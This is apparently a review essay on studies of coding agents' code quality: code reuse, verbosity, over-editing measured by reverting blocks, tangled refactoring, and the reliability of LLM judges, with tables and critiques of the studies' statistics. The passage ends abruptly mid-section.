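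That comparison would require constraints drawn from earlier pull requests. SWE-Shield takes some of its constraints from the review of the same pull request that fixed the issue, and it counts a suggestion as adopted only if the original code went against it. The human author's first version therefore breaks these constraints by definition. Agents may well do worse than people on the remaining constraints, but these results can't establish that. After all, Django's contributor made the `distinct()` mistake that Gemini 3 Pro later repeated.

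### Ignored helpers and duplicated code

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use the functions a project already has. The agents received 75 series of five feature requests for five Python libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests and reference solutions that call existing functions. Each request describes what the new feature should do but doesn't name the library functions that would help. The agent starts each request in a new session, with the code it wrote for earlier requests still in the repository. From the second request on, it also gets a list of the functions it wrote before and is encouraged to reuse them.

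The researchers then counted how many of the functions called by the reference solution the agent's code also called. These are the results from September 2026 for the agent program OpenCode:

| Model | Library functions reused | Own earlier functions reused | Requests with all tests passed | Series with duplicated logic by the fifth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
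| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |

The share of series containing duplicated logic rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, averaged over these models and two agent programs. The share of tests passed hardly changed.

Agents missed library functions partly because they read fewer of them in later requests, falling from 83.6% of the relevant ones during the first request to 35.4% during the fifth. A failure to read doesn't explain why they rewrote their own code, since they opened at least 98.9% of their relevant earlier functions and still left many unused. In another experiment, giving Qwen3.7-plus the list of its earlier functions raised reuse of its own code from 30.0% to 67.8%. Giving it the full source of those functions without the list left reuse at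 29.2%. A short index seems to be more useful than the code, though Ma and colleagues point out that only the version with the list also encouraged the model to reuse code.

The models that reused more code also passed more tests. This is compatible with the SWE-Shield result, which compares patches from the same agent. A stronger model may be better at both, even if its passing patches are no more likely to follow conventions than its failing ones.

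Code counts as duplicating an existing function's logic if it doesn't call that function but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls, excluding Python's built-ins. The measure ignores functions that call fewer than three others, so it would miss many small helpers such as `slugify()`. It may also flag an agent that had a good reason to combine the same functions differently. The reuse rates have a similar weakness, because they treat one model's solution as the standard for what an agent should have called. Ma and colleagues did not have people attempt the same tasks.

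*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, January 2026) compares agents with people using 617 real pull requests to one project, crewAI. It represents every function as a list of numbers that reflects what the code does, then measures how similar each new function is to the existing ones. Each pull request's score is the similarity of its closest match, which averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

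This is some evidence that agents duplicate more, but it is weaker than the ratio of nearly two to one suggests. The score measures similarity, not the number of duplicates. A pull request that adds ten functions also has more chances of a close match than one that adds one, whoever wrote it. People may also choose different tasks from the ones they give to agents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one project may not represent others.

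### Verbose code and overgrown functions

Over a longer series of changes, an agent's own early decisions become the project's existing design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them in stages (196 in total). The agents saw a description of the program's behaviour at each stage but never the tests. No agent passed every test for any complete program.

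The researchers measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. For each function $f$, they calculate

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)},$$

where $CC$ is the number of independent paths through the function and $SLOC$ is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a $CC$ above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with 12 paths and four functions of 25 lines with 3 paths each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others have 15 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

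That is close to the agents' average. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the last version the agent had replaced it with a handwritten loop that repeats the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

Across all models, verbosity averaged 0.44 and erosion 0.68, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the GitHub projects. However, the patterns for wasteful code came partly from observed cases and from complaints on social media. Orlanski and colleagues designed them to catch the habits of agents, so they may catch the habits of people less well. The first release of the benchmark also had a language model look for features that nobody requested,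 but the paper's verbosity score leaves these out.

Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher verbosity than Opus 4.5 (0.48 vs. 0.43) and higher erosion (0.76 vs. 0.70). GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 Codex, with verbosity falling from 0.50 to 0.32 and erosion from 0.73 to 0.49.

The instructions made a large difference too. The main experiment told agents to implement the specification and added that this was all they needed to do. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed kinds of excess to avoid, and another that asked for a written plan first:

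| | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, specification only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with a list of excesses to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with a plan first | 0.25 | 0.29 | 8.2% |
| 473 GitHub projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | not applicable |

When given the list of excesses, GPT-5.5 wrote code about as verbose as that of the human projects and less eroded. So part of the difference between agents and people in the main experiment comes from telling agents that only the specification mattered. But fewer programs were correct when agents had the list, and in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage.

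It is also unclear how much harm erosion does. Its correlation was almost zero with the next stage's test results (-0.02) and 0.17 with the next stage's cost. The number of lines predicted cost much better, at 0.50. At least over three to eight stages, erosion barely predicts later failures, so it is a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgement about design.

Studies of real projects have found smaller effects. Orlanski and colleagues compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the GitHub projects, and found a median increase of 0.002 in verbosity and 0.014 in erosion. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural smells (signs of poor overall structure) after Java projects adopted agents. People may be rejecting or repairing the worst code before merging it, or agents may have written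 too little of these projects to move the averages. The GitHub comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't separate agents' commits from everyone else's.

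## How much extra editing and refactoring is proportionate?

On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches are usually much longer than the developers' own fixes, mostly because they include tests. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, compared 18 models and found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. This ratio doesn't prove over-editing, because it counts the agents' tests but not the developers', which SWE-bench stores separately from their fix. Without test files, the median ratio is 1.09. When documentation and comments are also excluded, it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

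### Reverting one block at a time

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft measure whether each part of a patch is needed. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), starts with a patch that passes the task's tests, along with a record of the steps the agent took to write it.

1. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two runs with a single unchanged line between them count as one block. A new file is also one block.
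2. Replay the agent's edits to find the step that last changed each block, and label that step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up.
3. Revert one block, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the tests. If they fail, the block is needed.
4. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

*Necessity precision* is the share of blocks that are needed. For a patch with $k$ blocks $u_1, \dots, u_k$, it is

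$$NP = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} n(u_i),$$

where $n(u_i)$ is 1 if the tests fail without block $u_i$ and 0 if they still pass. The main results cover only blocks of code. The benchmark overwrites the agent's test files with its own before grading, so reverting an agent's tests almost never changes the result.

Suppose the request is "Orders without a discount crash. Charge the full price, rounded to the nearest cent." The test orders an item priced at 19.999 with no discount and expects a total of 20.00. An agent submits five blocks:

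| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Round the total to two decimal places | fail | needed |
| When reading the order, replace a missing discount with 0 | pass | unneeded |
| When calculating the total, treat a missing discount as 0 | pass | unneeded |
| If the price isn't a valid number, use 0 instead of raising an error | pass | unneeded |
| Rename a local variable | pass | unneeded |

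The necessity precision is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2. This is too low, because the two discount blocks do the same job in different places. The test passes if either one is removed but crashes if both are, so a working fix needs the rounding and one of the discount blocks. DRA restores each block before it reverts the next, so it can't detect this. If it left each unneeded block out while testing the rest, it would remove one discount block, keep the other because the test would then crash without it, and end with a two-block patch whose necessity precision is 1. Such a patch is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single block makes the tests fail.

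Reverting one block at a time can also make a patch look better than it is. Suppose an agent renames a function and updates its only call, which is in another file. Reverting either block alone leaves the program calling a function that doesn't exist, so both blocks count as needed, but reverting both together would just restore the old name. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that groups of blocks may be removable together. Renaming a function or changing its parameters usually affects several blocks that depend on one another, so necessity precision will count many unnecessary refactorings as needed.

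### What the extra edits are

Goel and colleagues applied DRA to 7,660 test-passing patches that agents had written with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. They count both test edits and unneeded blocks as extra edits. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code and 13% documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, where most tasks are new features, 58% were code.

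A reviewer may be glad to have the tests that agents add. When Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code, those tests caught 68.1% of them, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

On SWE-bench Verified, the average necessity precision for code was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents (0.797) and developers (0.785) scored about the same.

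These per-patch averages understate the share of unneeded code in both groups' patches. A patch with a single block of code automatically scores 1, since reverting that block restores the original bug, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. Across all patches combined, 26% of the agents' code blocks and 33% of the developers' are unneeded.

Of the agents' 3,987 unneeded code blocks, 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, and only 154 came from debugging steps. A clean-up, automatic or manual, therefore has to examine the fix itself.

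The choice of model matters more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Running the same models in other agent programs hardly changed their scores. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of -0.59 between the share of tasks solved and necessity precision.

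### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

A block that the tests don't need may still affect how the program behaves. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write probes, which are short scripts that run the changed code with various inputs. They ran each probe on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' patch. Of the 3,559 such blocks they probed on SWE-bench Verified, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on a nearby input. The block in the example that turns an invalid price into 0 also changes behaviour, because it would let a customer order the item for free.

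The probes also allow other definitions of a needed block. The comparison between agents and developers depends on which one is used:

| A block is needed if reverting it | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes the tests fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | -4.5 points |
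| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The reversal in the middle row comes largely from how that definition works. Grading the developers' patch under it means comparing the patch with itself. Every block that changes behaviour then counts as needed, because "the developers' patch also has" that behaviour. That is why the developers score 0.970 in both of the last two rows. An agent gets credit for untested behaviour only if the developers added the same behaviour. So the -4.5 points mostly measure how often agents and developers disagree about untested cases, and they don't show that agents do more unnecessary work.

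The test-based definition has the opposite fault, because it penalises anyone who handles a case the tests don't cover. On SWE-bench Pro, only about half of the code blocks in the developers' own patches were needed to pass the tests. It would be strange to call the other half over-editing when the project's maintainers had accepted it.

An edit is therefore only unnecessary relative to some standard, and a claim about over-editing should name the standard. The most informative result may be the breakdown of what the developers' patch did in the cases where an agent's block was unneeded by the tests:

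| Result of the probes | Share of unneeded agent blocks |
|---|---|
| The developers' patch behaved like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| The developers' patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developers' patch matched neither version | 8.4% |
| The block made no difference | 11.5% |

The 44.6% amounts to 1,586 blocks that changed behaviour in a way the tests didn't require and the developers didn't choose. That is about 10% of all the code blocks agents wrote, or roughly one for every four patches. It is probably the best available estimate of how often agents over-edit on these tasks, but it covers only patches that passed the tests and leaves out refactoring that preserves behaviour.

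Some of these 1,586 blocks may be acceptable, as Wang and colleagues' undecided cases suggest. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or over-editing, but the labelling has not happened, so nobody knows how many of the flagged blocks a reviewer would remove.

### Refactoring in agents' bug fixes

DRA can miss refactoring, so a separate method is needed to count it. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RefactoringMiner, which compares the structure of Java code before and after a change and recognises about a hundred kinds of refactoring. They ran it on 3,691 agent patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. The patches came from three agent programs and 12 models from 2025 or earlier.

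Tangled refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers' patches for the same issues. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. The developers' rate is based on only 128 patches and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but the gap between the two rates is about 15 points.

Tian and colleagues also report that agents used 73 kinds of refactoring and developers used 46. However, the agents made 2,429 refactorings and the developers only 224, and a larger sample will usually contain more kinds. The agent program OpenHands, which made a similar number of refactorings to the developers (272), used only 36 kinds, fewer than the developers did.

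The agents refactored in 30% of their patches for issues where the developers had refactored, and in 17% of their patches for the other issues. This suggests that some tasks call for restructuring and that agents partly respond to this. Still, the agents did not refactor in 70% of their patches for issues where the developers had. Some of those agents may have found a simpler fix, and others may have worked around a design that the developers improved.

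### When refactoring runs away

An average of 0.66 refactorings per patch doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Tian and colleagues describe two pull requests from outside their sample. In one, the task was to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In the other, the task was to raise a timeout in a flaky test (one that fails intermittently on the same code). The agent added so much extra code that a developer told it to keep the changes to the "absolute minimum" and explained that test code didn't need defensive checks.

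In two of the sample's patches, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a whole library back to an earlier version, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, so Tian and colleagues excluded both patches from the averages. That was sensible for measuring refactoring, but either patch would still have been a serious problem for a user who received it.

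A size limit is a poor test of ordinary patches, but even a generous limit would have stopped a change to 89 files for a three-line task.

### Compilation and correctness

Java code must compile before it can run, which makes some refactoring mistakes easy to detect. Tian and colleagues found that the odds of a patch compiling were 58% lower if it contained tangled refactoring (odds ratio 0.42), after adjusting for the model, task difficulty, patch size and several other factors.

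They found no significant link overall between refactoring and passing the tests (odds ratio 1.09), but that figure combines kinds of refactoring with opposite results. Changes to methods (the functions that belong to a class) were associated with lower odds of passing (odds ratio 0.22), while removals, such as deleting a parameter, were associated with higher odds (4.56). The overall figure therefore doesn't show that refactoring has no effect on correctness, though these associations don't prove that the refactoring caused the failures or successes.

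One of their cases shows how a change to a method can break a patch. Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data, has a class that must provide a method called `deserialize` with two parameters. The issue called for a version that also accepts an existing value to update. The developers added a second method, while one agent changed the method that was already there:

```java
// Developers: keep the old method and add another
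deserialize(parser, context)
deserialize(parser, context, intoValue)

// Agent: replace the old method
deserialize(parser, context, intoValue)
```

The compiler rejected the agent's version because the required two-parameter method no longer existed. Python doesn't check this before the code runs, so a similar mistake there might go unnoticed until some untested code called the method the old way.

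### Repairing tangled refactorings

Tian and colleagues built a tool, RefUntangle, to repair such patches after the agent has finished. A language model receives the issue, the patch and RefactoringMiner's list of refactorings. For each refactoring, it judges whether the fix depends on it (necessity) and whether it fits with the rest of the code without causing errors (safety). The two answers determine what happens next:

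| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | keep | fix |
| **Unnecessary** | remove | remove |

The model then rewrites the patch according to these decisions. Tian and colleagues tried this on patches that had not solved their issue and that the model had marked for repair. The share that compiled rose from 19.75% to 29.62% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18.92% to 47.03% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewrite, only 6 of 476 patches with DeepSeek and 16 of 370 with Gemini passed all the tests.

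The RefUntangle paper doesn't report what happens if the same model receives only the broken patch and an instruction to make it work. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from analysing the refactorings and how much from giving a patch a second attempt, often with a newer model than the one that wrote it. The evaluation also left out patches that already solved their issue, so the results don't show how often RefUntangle would break a working fix.

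It is also uncertain which refactorings are necessary. DeepSeek labelled 46% of them unnecessary and Gemini 58%, although the sets they assessed differed slightly. DeepSeek marked 71% of the patches for repair and Gemini 50%. Tian and colleagues did not have people check these labels on a large scale.

Their example of a successful repair comes from Gson, another Java data library. The issue required a new setting, `nullSafe`, and the agent passed it to the right places. But it also pasted a test class over the top of a source file, which RefactoringMiner reported as "Move Class". RefUntangle removed the pasted code and kept the setting, and the patch then compiled and passed the tests. The repair was useful, but the pasted code was a botched edit and hardly a refactoring in the usual sense. Similar accidents may explain part of the link between refactoring and compilation failures.

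### Refactoring in agents' everyday work

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) that people made with coding agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects. Nearly nine in ten came from OpenAI's Codex. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings, and 36.6% of them were in commits whose messages didn't indicate any refactoring. These unmentioned refactorings were concentrated in 1,882 commits, an average of ten in each.

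The 36.6% figure probably underestimates tangling. Horikawa and colleagues searched the commit messages for a list of patterns, including any word starting with "fix", "add" or "chang". A commit called "Fix login error" that also renamed five variables would therefore count as intentional refactoring.

They also cite a study in which agents refactored more often than people (24.9% of cases compared with 14.9%), the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because the study covered everyday work, in which users often ask agents to clean up code. Only the benchmark result concerns refactoring that nobody requested.

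Agents' intentional refactoring had small measurable benefits. Changes to both a method's interface and its contents, such as splitting one method into two, shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines. The median change in the number of design problems that an automatic tool detected was zero. Clearer names may help readers without affecting either measure, but these results give little support for adding unrequested clean-up to a bug fix.

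### Should refactoring go into the same change?

Programmers disagreed about how much extra editing is proportionate long before coding agents existed. Tian and colleagues review older research that distinguishes "root-canal" refactoring, done as a separate job, from "floss" refactoring, done a little at a time during other work. They also cite a 2022 study by Herbold and colleagues, which found that only about half the code in bug-fixing commits contributed directly to the fix.

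*The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) is an early argument for keeping unrelated changes in separate commits. As Goel and colleagues summarise it, tangled changes distort data about defects. If a commit fixes a bug in one file and renames a variable in nine others, anyone counting the files changed by bug fixes will record ten faulty files instead of one.

Extra refactoring also has more immediate drawbacks. When a change mixes a fix with clean-up, the reviewer has to check that the fix works and that everything else still behaves as before. If the fix turns out to be wrong, undoing the commit also undoes the clean-up. Restructuring can also conflict with other people's unfinished work. *On the Influence of Refactoring Types on Merge Effort* (2026) found that merging parallel versions of a project took more effort when developers had refactored in both versions. The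 paper reports this as an association and doesn't claim that refactoring caused the extra effort.

Some fixes, though, are worse without refactoring. Suppose a bug fix needs ten lines of logic that already exist in the middle of another function. The agent can copy them or move them into a helper that both places call. Copying keeps the diff small but breaks the norm of reusing existing code. Creating the helper follows that norm but requires editing a function that had nothing wrong with it.

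Copying the ten lines scores higher on necessity precision than moving them into a shared helper. If the agent pastes the lines in as one block, the tests fail without it and the patch scores 1. The version with a helper has three blocks: the helper, the new call, and the edit that makes the old function use the helper. Reverting that last edit restores the old function's own copy of the logic, so the tests still pass, the edit counts as unneeded, and the score falls to 2/3. Using this score as a target or to select training examples would therefore encourage the duplication that Ma and colleagues found in agents' code. Goel and colleagues do suggest removing unneeded blocks from training examples.

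The Gson fix also needed some restructuring, since the new setting had to reach the code that used it. The developers added a parameter to a constructor (the method that creates an object) and kept a version with the old parameters for existing callers. The agent added the parameter without keeping the old version, which broke any code that still used it.

Most of the arguments against tangling still allow refactoring if it is kept separate from the fix. An agent can move the shared logic into a helper in one commit and fix the bug in the next. Horikawa and colleagues similarly recommend that users tell agents to avoid refactoring outside the task and to put clean-up in separate commits or pull requests. Separating the changes seems a good default, because it takes little extra work when an agent is making them and the reviewer can accept the fix without the clean-up. A single commit makes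 more sense when the restructuring has no purpose without the fix, as with the `nullSafe` parameter.

Separating the commits doesn't make 16,881 lines of restructuring proportionate to a three-line task, however. The restructuring still has to be worth reviewing.

### What would show that a refactoring was proportionate?

Neither passing tests nor the size of the diff can establish how much extra editing and refactoring is proportionate. Horikawa and colleagues argue that agents should supply evidence of a refactoring's safety and value. For refactoring within a fix, three comparisons would provide most of that evidence.

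To check whether a refactoring belongs in a fix, someone can revert all of it, including every block that depends on it, and then write the most direct fix that works. If that fix has to copy existing logic, add another special case or edit the same condition in six places, the refactoring has a clear benefit. If it is a one-line change that fits the existing design, the refactoring does not belong in the same change. An agent could produce both versions with little effort, and the reviewer could compare the two diffs.

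If the refactoring is in its own commit, the project's tests should give the same results before and after it, without any edits to the values they expect. Probes like those of Goel and colleagues can reveal differences that the tests miss. They work better here than for a bug fix, because a refactoring shouldn't change behaviour at all, so any difference needs an explanation. For a library, the old ways of calling public functions should also still work, as the developers ensured in Gson.

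An open issue about the same design problem, or a past review in which a maintainer asked for the same restructuring, is evidence that the maintainers want the refactoring. Another contributor's unfinished work on the same files is a reason to wait.

The first comparison still requires judgement, since people may disagree about how much duplication justifies a new helper. None of these studies asked maintainers to choose between a direct fix and a refactored one for the same issue. Such an experiment would measure proportionality more directly than counting refactorings or reverting blocks. It should include issues where the developers themselves refactored, because otherwise an agent that never refactored would get a perfect score.

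## How reliably can a learned judge decide?

Tests and scripts can't answer some questions, such as whether a patch catches too many exceptions or whether a rewrite was worth a reviewer's time. A maintainer could, but not for thousands of patches. A *learned judge* is a language model that reads a change and decides whether it meets a norm. Yu and colleagues used one to find that agents violated design constraints on 36 to 43% of issues, so any errors the judge made affect those rates.

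### A panel of three models

For each ruling, the judge in SWE-Shield receives the issue, one design constraint and the agent's patch. The constraint includes the options reviewers considered and the condition for each. The judge first decides whether the patch meets an option's condition and, if it does, whether the patch follows or contradicts that option. It returns a verdict of Satisfied, Violated or Neutral, along with its reasoning and a confidence score.

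Three different models do this independently. Satisfied and Violated each need at least two votes, and the system records everything else as Neutral. These are three ways the panel could vote on the broad version of Django's `lock()`:

| First model | Second model | Third model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Violated | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Violated | Satisfied | Neutral | Neutral |

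The last row shows a flaw in the protocol. Neutral is supposed to mean that the constraint doesn't apply, but here two models thought it did and disagreed about whether the patch followed it. A separate label for such disputes would be more useful, since these cases most need human review.

The judge's three inputs don't include the rest of the repository, so it can apply a specific rule about `lock()` but not a principle that depends on the function's callers.

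The judge also works with rules that people have checked. Annotators discarded 27% of the matches between constraints and issues. The matching relied on the pull request that fixed each issue, but a new issue doesn't have one yet when an agent starts work. In everyday use, the judge would get more irrelevant and vague rules, so it would probably be less accurate than in the benchmark.

### Scoring fit with the repository

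Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, use a different kind of judge. Their benchmark has 242 tasks reconstructed from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. An agent's patch must pass hidden tests and then a quality judge's review against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria.

A language model writes a rubric for each task after studying the repository. The model must support every convention in the rubric with the user's instructions, the project's policies and settings, or consistent practice in the existing code. The criteria cover clarity, design and repository fit. For example, in a task that changes a project's automatic checks, a patch fails the design criteria if it defines the same check in two places. New Python commands must run through `uv`, the tool the project already uses for Python commands, to meet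 the repository-fit criteria.

Under each heading, the judge gives 0 for a defect that should block the merge, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for clearly good work. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scores the patch three times. The patch passes if the median of the three totals is at least 3 out of 6 and no heading gets a 0 more than once. In these made-up examples, each group of numbers gives clarity, design and repository fit:

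| Patch | First scoring | Second scoring | Third scoring | Median total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but acceptable | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | pass |
| One objection to its fit | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | pass |
| Good code, wrong conventions | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 | fail |

This judge rejected 50 of the 2,423 agent attempts that passed the tests (2.1%). In SWE-Shield, at least 28% of Gemini 3 Pro's test-passing patches broke a constraint. The tasks and standards differ. A single broken constraint fails an issue in SWE-Shield, while a patch with several minor faults can still score 1 under every heading. On a second set of tasks, from one company's private repository, Lu and colleagues' judge rejected 13 of 103 test-passing attempts (12.6%).

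The rubrics also leave out over-editing. Under the instructions for writing them, "unrelated extra work bundled in the patch is neither rewarded nor penalized". An agent that rewrote half a module to fix one line could therefore get full marks if the new code was tidy.

Some of the problems the judge catches can be found without it. For example, an agent's redesign of a homepage passed the tests but got 0 for repository fit in all three scorings. The agent had put some closing brackets on a new line, contrary to the project's settings for Prettier, a program that formats code automatically. Running Prettier would have fixed the brackets, and it's hard to see why they should block a merge.

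Lu and colleagues also ran the judge on the developers' own patches, and 34 of 309 (11.0%) failed. They dropped those tasks from the benchmark, reasoning that either the original code was poor or the rubric was too harsh. Unless a person checks the 34, we can't know how many were false alarms. Dropping them also makes the judge look more lenient on the remaining tasks.

Four of the company's engineers reviewed a sample of 28 tasks and endorsed at least 97% of the rubric criteria under each heading. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but not that the judge applies them correctly. Testing that would require people to score the same patches as the judge.

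### How often the judges agree with each other

In SWE-Shield, at least two of the three models agreed in 95.25% of cases, which Yu and colleagues describe as strong consistency. But if each model picked one of the three labels at random, at least two would still agree in 78% of cases. Of the 27 possible combinations of votes, 6 contain three different labels and the other 21 contain at least two matching votes.

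The figure is also a poor measure of how often any two of the models agree. If all three gave the same verdict in 95.25% of cases, every pair would agree at least that often. If exactly two agreed in each of those cases, the figure would still be 95.25%, but an average pair would agree only 32% of the time, slightly less than chance. If the models never used Neutral, the figure would be 100% whatever their verdicts, since three votes between two labels always produce a majority.

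Even real agreement is only useful if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. Models that learned from much the same public code may well share some wrong ideas about what counts as a broad exception. Lu and colleagues' method of asking one model three times is more exposed to this problem, because it evens out chance variation between runs but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

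### How often they agree with people

Comparing verdicts with human judgement is a better test. Yu and colleagues sampled 318 of the agents' patches and had two experienced developers assess the panel's verdicts. They report 80.8% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

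These two results can't both describe one comparison with three labels. If both sides use the labels equally often, chance agreement is 1/3, and 80.8% agreement gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.808 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.71.$$

Chance agreement ($p_e$) can fall a little below 1/3 if the two sides use the labels at different rates. But they disagree on only 19.2% of cases, so their rates can't differ by much. This means $p_e$ is at least 0.315, which caps kappa at 0.72. A kappa of 0.79 would need chance agreement of 7%, about the level for fourteen equally common labels.

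One possible explanation is that the kappa measures agreement between the two developers, while the 80.8% is their agreement with the panel. If the 80.8% is right and the labels occur about as often as they do in Claude Sonnet 4.5's SWE-Shield results, kappa would be about 0.68, which is still respectable.

Goel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each sort the 80 blocks that await human labels into required, over-editing and unsure. The two models agreed on 72 blocks (90%), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.63. One label must have been much more common than the others, which makes chance agreement more likely.

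There are other reasons to treat 80.8% with caution. With 318 patches, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Yu and colleagues write that the developers "independently assess the judgments produced by the LLM ensemble", which suggests that they saw the panel's verdicts before giving their own. People who see a plausible verdict with reasons attached tend to accept it. Goel and colleagues plan to have people approve or override the models' labels. They warn of the same problem and intend to report how often people override the labels.

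More importantly, a single agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 patches contain a violation and the judge is wrong about 19 patches. It might have missed 19 violations and raised no false alarms, or caught all 40 and wrongly flagged 19 of the 60 acceptable patches. The first judge would let almost half the violations through, while the second would stop them all but make reviewers spend time on acceptable patches.

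Human agreement has limits too. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about 51 patches. On cases like these, a judge that always gives a firm verdict expresses more certainty than its human checkers could have.

### Models that audit their own patches

Goel and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately for the narrower question of which blocks of code a patch doesn't need. They showed each model an issue and the patch it had written, and asked it to justify each block and drop any it couldn't justify. They adapted a prompt in which the model must, for each block, "state in one line why it is required to resolve the issue". Three models were no longer available, so a related model audited each one's patches. The auditing models had no tools, so they couldn't run the code or look anything up in the repository.

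The alternative was to let tests decide. This method reverts blocks one at a time and leaves each one out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. It never removes the last remaining block of code. In the results below, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed:

| | Model audits its own patch | Tests decide |
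|---|---|---|
| Code blocks examined | 13,729 | 5,060 |
| Blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Needed blocks removed by mistake | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Patches that still worked afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The audit misses nearly two thirds of the unneeded blocks but seldom breaks anything. It judged 86% of all blocks correctly, but that figure is a poor guide to how many unneeded blocks it misses, because an auditor that never removed anything would have scored 83%.

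The gap in precision is smaller than it looks, because the two methods were applied to different patches. Unneeded blocks made up 17% of the audit's sample and 12% of the other method's. When fewer blocks are unneeded, a larger share of any method's removals will be mistakes. With the same error rates on a sample with 12% unneeded blocks, the audit's precision would be about 56%.

The 89.1% figure also understates the risk of the test-based method. Of its 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one block of code, which the method never removes. All the breakages must therefore be among the other 1,027, where about one patch in four stopped working. Most of the wrongly removed blocks handled cases that neither set of tests covered. The method also needs a test command that passes reliably, which only 37% of the patches had, whereas a model can audit almost any patch.

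Combining the methods makes the clean-up safer but less thorough. The two methods agreed on removing 229 blocks from the 2,344 patches that both could handle, and 155 of those blocks (67.7%) were unneeded. The patches still worked in 98.3% of cases, but recall fell to 27.1%.

All of these figures depend on which of Goel and colleagues' three standards decides what is unneeded. The results above use the one in the middle row:

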